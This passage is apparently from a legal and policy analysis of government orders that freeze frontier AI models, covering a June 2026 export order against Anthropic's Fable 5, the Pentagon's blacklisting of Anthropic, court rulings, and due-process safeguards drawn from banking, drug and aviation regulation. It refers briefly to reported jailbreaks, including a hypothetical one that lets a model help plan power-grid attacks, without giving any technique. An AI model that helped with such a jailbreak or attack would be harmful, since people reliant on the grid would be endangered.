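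The study covers companies' own decisions about where to launch, so it can't show what a freeze order would do. It also doesn't measure what users lost by waiting or what the privacy rules protected. But it suggests that a regulator can delay products without ordering a delay, because companies may hold back when they don't know how officials will apply a rule. The researchers think clearer guidance on data protection may be one reason the delays became rarer, which is an argument for publishing the triggers for a freeze in advance. They found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed a release, but their data end before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August.

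Customers seldom lose everything in a freeze. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available in June, so Legion's loss was the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model for 18 days. An older model is a worse fallback for security teams, who may face attackers with newer ones. In the earlier invented example, people other than Halden bear $13.6 million of the freeze's $50 million cost.

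An unsafe model also has victims, but they are harder to identify in advance. Legion could describe its losses to a judge, while the people who would lose power in an attack planned with H-4 don't know that they would be affected, and most have no contract with Halden. In the example, they would receive most of the $80 million benefit from the freeze. If the testers are wrong about the jailbreak, nobody receives that benefit and the $50 million is wasted.

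### Licensing without a law

A freeze can impose these costs even when officials act in good faith. Some critics of the June order think officials could also abuse the power deliberately. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes this argument most fully. The think tank argues that the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, all without explicit authority from Congress. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and the think tank considers it voluntary in name only.

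Its examples of abuse are hypothetical. Officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse the same access to the Democratic National Committee. A president could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Officials could also demand changes to a model's political answers in return for approving its release.

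There is no public evidence that any of this has happened, and the center is a liberal group highly critical of President Trump. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Its point about secrecy is still good, because outsiders can't tell a safety decision from a favour if the standards are secret. Lutnick said in June that the talks with Anthropic had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune (2026)). He may have meant only that the model would not help foreign hackers, but the detailed terms remain undisclosed.

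The government has serious reasons to act fast and quietly. Publishing a jailbreak would help attackers use it, and a public warning would give them time to exploit it before the order took effect. Secrecy is also normal in export control. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends chip companies unpublished letters requiring a licence to supply particular customers in China. The June letter was unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world. Officials told Fox Business that their dealings with Anthropic had created a lack of trust, which would make it harder to rely on a private promise to fix the fault.

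Just Security noted speculation that the government had targeted Anthropic because of an earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Two weeks later, officials also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which is some evidence against this. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It warned that applying the June standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier models. Amodei had proposed a similar blocking power in an essay that month, informed by outside assessments and protected against political favouritism. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who supported Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon,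 contrasted Amodei's proposal with what he called a "standardless export letter".

Anthropic has an interest in procedures that slow the government down. Congress should therefore judge each proposed procedure by how it would work when a developer is hiding a fault, as well as when it is trying to fix one.

### The Pentagon's blacklist in two courts

The earlier dispute was over military use of Claude. In the fall of 2025, the Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, told Anthropic to remove all its limits on how the military could use the model. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without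 the limits.

On the day of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in San Francisco ruled against the government. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's entire rationale as a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The main risk cited in the memo was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation.

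Anthropic showed that it could not do this, because it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government did not contest the evidence and relied instead on a lack of "trust", citing the company's criticism in the press. The judge found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process. She also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract with the company it called a threat.

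This case is a strong argument for advance notice, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the technical mistake if the Pentagon had shown it the memo before acting. The judge held that, unless there is a particular need for urgency, the government must notify a company before labelling it a national-security risk, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply at least in writing. An emergency can justify holding the hearing afterwards, for instance when a suspected terrorist group might move its money before the government could freeze it.

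On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, in a case concerning a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains (D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026)). The majority decided that the Pentagon had enough grounds to treat the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national-security risk (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)). At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer had said that the Pentagon needed to act too quickly to use a milder measure. Anthropic's lawyer answered that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying from the company (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

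The two rulings can formally coexist. The government argued that the designations were distinct actions under different statutes, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But in practice, Anthropic's protection in a single dispute depended on which law officials had used. That supports making one statute the only route to a safety freeze, as the July FRONTIER Act tried to do for catastrophic risks.

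Anthropic could still sell Claude to ordinary customers under either designation, so neither was a freeze. But a freeze can take away far more than the chance to compete for government contracts, so courts would probably expect at least as much process before one. The administration mainly argues that judges should defer to it on national security. The San Francisco judge agreed that it is owed deference but still required evidence. In March, 149 former judges had urged the same approach, arguing that courts must still check whether officials followed the law (MLex (2026)).

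### Regulators that do too little

A regulator can also fail by leaving a dangerous model on sale. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that the government had to improvise a response to the reported weakness in Fable 5, which apparently caught it by surprise. He thinks building a capable regulator takes more than a few months, so the work has to begin before a crisis. He also doubts that the Commerce Department would prioritise strict oversight, because Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

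Private auditors may not make up for a reluctant regulator. Under Illinois's law, developers pay their own auditors, and Bullock found that the House draft he reviewed didn't make clear what would happen if a developer ignored an auditor's advice. Under either the law or the draft, Halden could pay for an audit, learn that H-4 was unsafe and keep selling it.

American law makes it hard to challenge a regulator's inaction. Halden can sue if the regulator freezes H-5, but people living near a vulnerable power grid usually can't sue if the regulator leaves it on sale. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners had asked the FDA to act against the use of certain drugs in executions. The Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law unless the statute gives them standards to apply.

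Congress could supply such a standard by setting a deadline, such as the 14 days proposed earlier for responding to a severe jailbreak. A court could then order a regulator that missed the deadline to decide, without telling it what to decide. An overworked agency might freeze business lines in doubtful cases just to avoid a lawsuit, so a narrow temporary restriction should also satisfy the duty to decide.

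### What each safeguard does

Suppose a regulator wants to freeze H-5 because testers report that the H-4 jailbreak also works on it. If the regulator gives notice first, Halden learns what the testers found before the order takes effect. It might show that they had tested an internal version without the usual filter. A day or two could be enough to settle that kind of dispute. If someone were already using the jailbreak in an attack, the regulator could act first and hear from Halden afterwards.

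Written reasons should state the evidence, the legal ground and why a narrower order would not be enough. They make it harder for officials to act for one reason and later defend the order with another, as happened with the Pentagon's memo.

A hearing should take place within days of an emergency order, before someone who had no part in issuing it. An expiry date on the order makes officials look at the evidence again. A deadline for answering Halden's repair plan keeps officials from extending the freeze through delay. If the regulator misses that deadline, a judge could order an answer within a week.

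Public notice of a freeze helps customers plan and lets outsiders compare how the regulator treats different companies, even if it leaves out technical details. A judge can read classified evidence in private, so secrecy alone isn't a good reason to rule out a court challenge.

### The rights of banks, drug companies and aircraft makers

American regulators in the sectors compared here can all act before a full hearing, but the companies then have quite different rights.

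| | Bank | Drug company testing a product | Aircraft maker facing action on its certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual steps before an order | Written charges, then a hearing 30 to 60 days later | The FDA tries to settle the problem by discussion | Written notice and a chance to answer |
| In an emergency | A temporary order takes effect when the bank receives it | The FDA can order a hold at once by telephone | The order takes effect immediately |
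| First check on the order | The bank has 10 days to ask a federal court to set it aside | The company can appeal to more senior FDA officials | An independent board reviews the claim of emergency within five days of a request |
| Later review | Federal appeals court | Federal court, though usually after appeals within the agency | The board decides the appeal within 60 days; a court can then review it |

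The bank rules come from the Federal Deposit Insurance Act and apply when a bank contests an order. Most banks instead sign a consent order, which gives up the right to a hearing and an appeal. Wells Fargo agreed to its growth cap in a consent order. A bank that depends on its regulator's goodwill may feel it has little choice but to sign, and an AI developer could face the same pressure.

A drug company has the weakest protection, because nobody outside the FDA promptly checks whether a hold was justified. This makes some sense, because nobody has yet shown that an experimental drug is safe and the company holds most of the evidence. The same reasoning applies better to H-5 before release than to H-4, which customers already use.

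Aviation has the most useful model for an AI emergency order. When the FAA issues an emergency order against a certificate, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, to review whether an emergency exists. If the board finds none, the order is suspended while the appeal continues. This procedure didn't apply to the 737 MAX grounding, because the FAA used a separate emergency power over the airlines and other operators flying the aircraft. Challenges to that kind of order go to a federal appeals court, so a company's rights depend on which power the FAA uses.

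In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court considered how long a regulator can delay a hearing. James Mallen was the president of a small bank in Iowa. After a grand jury charged him with making false statements, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) suspended him without a prior hearing. The law required a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within another 60 days. Mallen argued that the delay violated his right to due process.

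The justices unanimously ruled against him. They weighed how much the delay would hurt him, why the government needed it and how likely the suspension was to be a mistake. The public had a strong interest in confidence in banks, and the grand jury's indictment showed that the suspension was not baseless. The justices added that an unjustified delay could eventually become unconstitutional.

For Halden, a jailbreak that independent testers have reproduced could serve the same purpose as the indictment, but an anonymous tip or a rival's untested claim could not. The 90 days allowed in *Mallen* would be too long for an AI law, because they are about as long as Halden's whole 13-week freeze, but Congress can set a shorter limit than the Constitution requires.

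### The offshore drilling moratorium

Courts can also object that an order is too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, the Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet and stopped work at 33 wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the drillers, sued along with other companies.

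On June 22 Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium. He found that the department had not adequately explained why one company's disaster meant that every deepwater rig was an immediate danger, or why it had set the depth cutoff at 500 feet. The department's report had also given the impression that outside engineers endorsed the moratorium, when they had reviewed a different recommendation.

The department issued a new suspension on July 12, explaining it at greater length and basing its scope on the type of drilling equipment instead of depth. It lifted that order in October. The lawsuit therefore forced officials to give better reasons but only briefly kept them from suspending drilling.

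If Halden's jailbreak led a regulator to freeze every frontier developer, the same objection would apply. The regulator would need evidence that the other models shared the weakness, such as tests showing that the jailbreak worked on each of them. The case also matters to customers like Legion, because the companies that sued over the moratorium were suppliers to the industry and did not drill themselves. A law could state that customers and suppliers may challenge a freeze, and that a judge may combine their cases so that hundreds of separate lawsuits don't delay a decision.

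### Does freezing a model restrict speech?

A developer or its customers might also argue that a freeze violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the amendment covers AI models or their output. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to treat different parts of the technology differently. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write and discuss them. It probably doesn't protect a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because they are instructions to a machine. It probably does protect text that a person produces with a model, much as it protects text produced with any other tool.

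The strongest objection to a freeze is that it stops people from writing and reading before anyone has said anything illegal. Lawyers call this a prior restraint, and American courts are highly suspicious of it. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing secret documents about the Vietnam War because it could not meet the heavy burden of justifying a ban.

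Mark and Scher reply that approval rules for AI would look more like a permit system than censorship. Courts can accept a permit system that affects speech if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and if the government has to justify a refusal. Requiring a developer to prove its model safe would be hard to reconcile with the government's duty to justify a refusal. In Halden's case, the regulator could meet that duty by proving the test failure, and then require evidence of a repair.

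Much would depend on whether a court thought the order targeted ideas or dangerous functions. The government would have a good case for stopping a model that writes working attacks on a power grid, but a very poor one for freezing a model that criticises the president. Mark and Scher cite courts that upheld limits on software, including code for making untraceable guns, because of what the software does. They also cite a 2010 Supreme Court decision that let the government ban training for designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proving that an attack was imminent.

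Critics can answer that function and speech are hard to separate in a system whose main output is text. Safety training can also change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. A narrow freeze may look more like censorship than a broad one, because an order to block help with grid-control software singles out a topic, unlike an order to withdraw H-4. The narrow order still restricts far less speech. A regulator could reduce the problem by forbidding only working attack instructions and allowing general discussion of power grids.

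### The June order against these standards

| Safeguard | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Notice | A phone call about four hours before the letter; a source close to Anthropic said officials gave no details |
| Written reasons | A letter the same day that named a risk of diversion but gave no evidence |
| Prompt hearing | None, although Anthropic met officials almost daily |
| Expiry date | None |
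| Deadline for the regulator | None |
| Judicial review | Limited; a customer sued on day 11 |
| Disclosure | Bloomberg published the letter on June 16; the full terms for lifting the order remain undisclosed |

A court might also have questioned the legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives answers to questions, not the model's weights or code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

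The department could reply that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned about this. But under the rules, potential access to technology is not the same as releasing it, so the argument may not succeed.

Judicial review would have been hard to obtain because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but it would have more trouble arguing only that the evidence was weak. Legion's lawsuit challenged the department's legal authority, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week after it was filed.

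A hearing within 30 days would also have come too late, because the episode lasted only 18 days. Under a procedure like the one for aircraft certificates, Anthropic could have asked for a review by June 14 and had a decision by June 19. An independent panel could have compared Fable 5's answers with those of other models and asked CAISI why it had cleared the release days earlier. The panel might have narrowed the order to the Amazon technique or lifted it for American allies. It might also have kept the restrictions on Mythos 5 if officials had shown it good evidence that the model could reach a foreign military.
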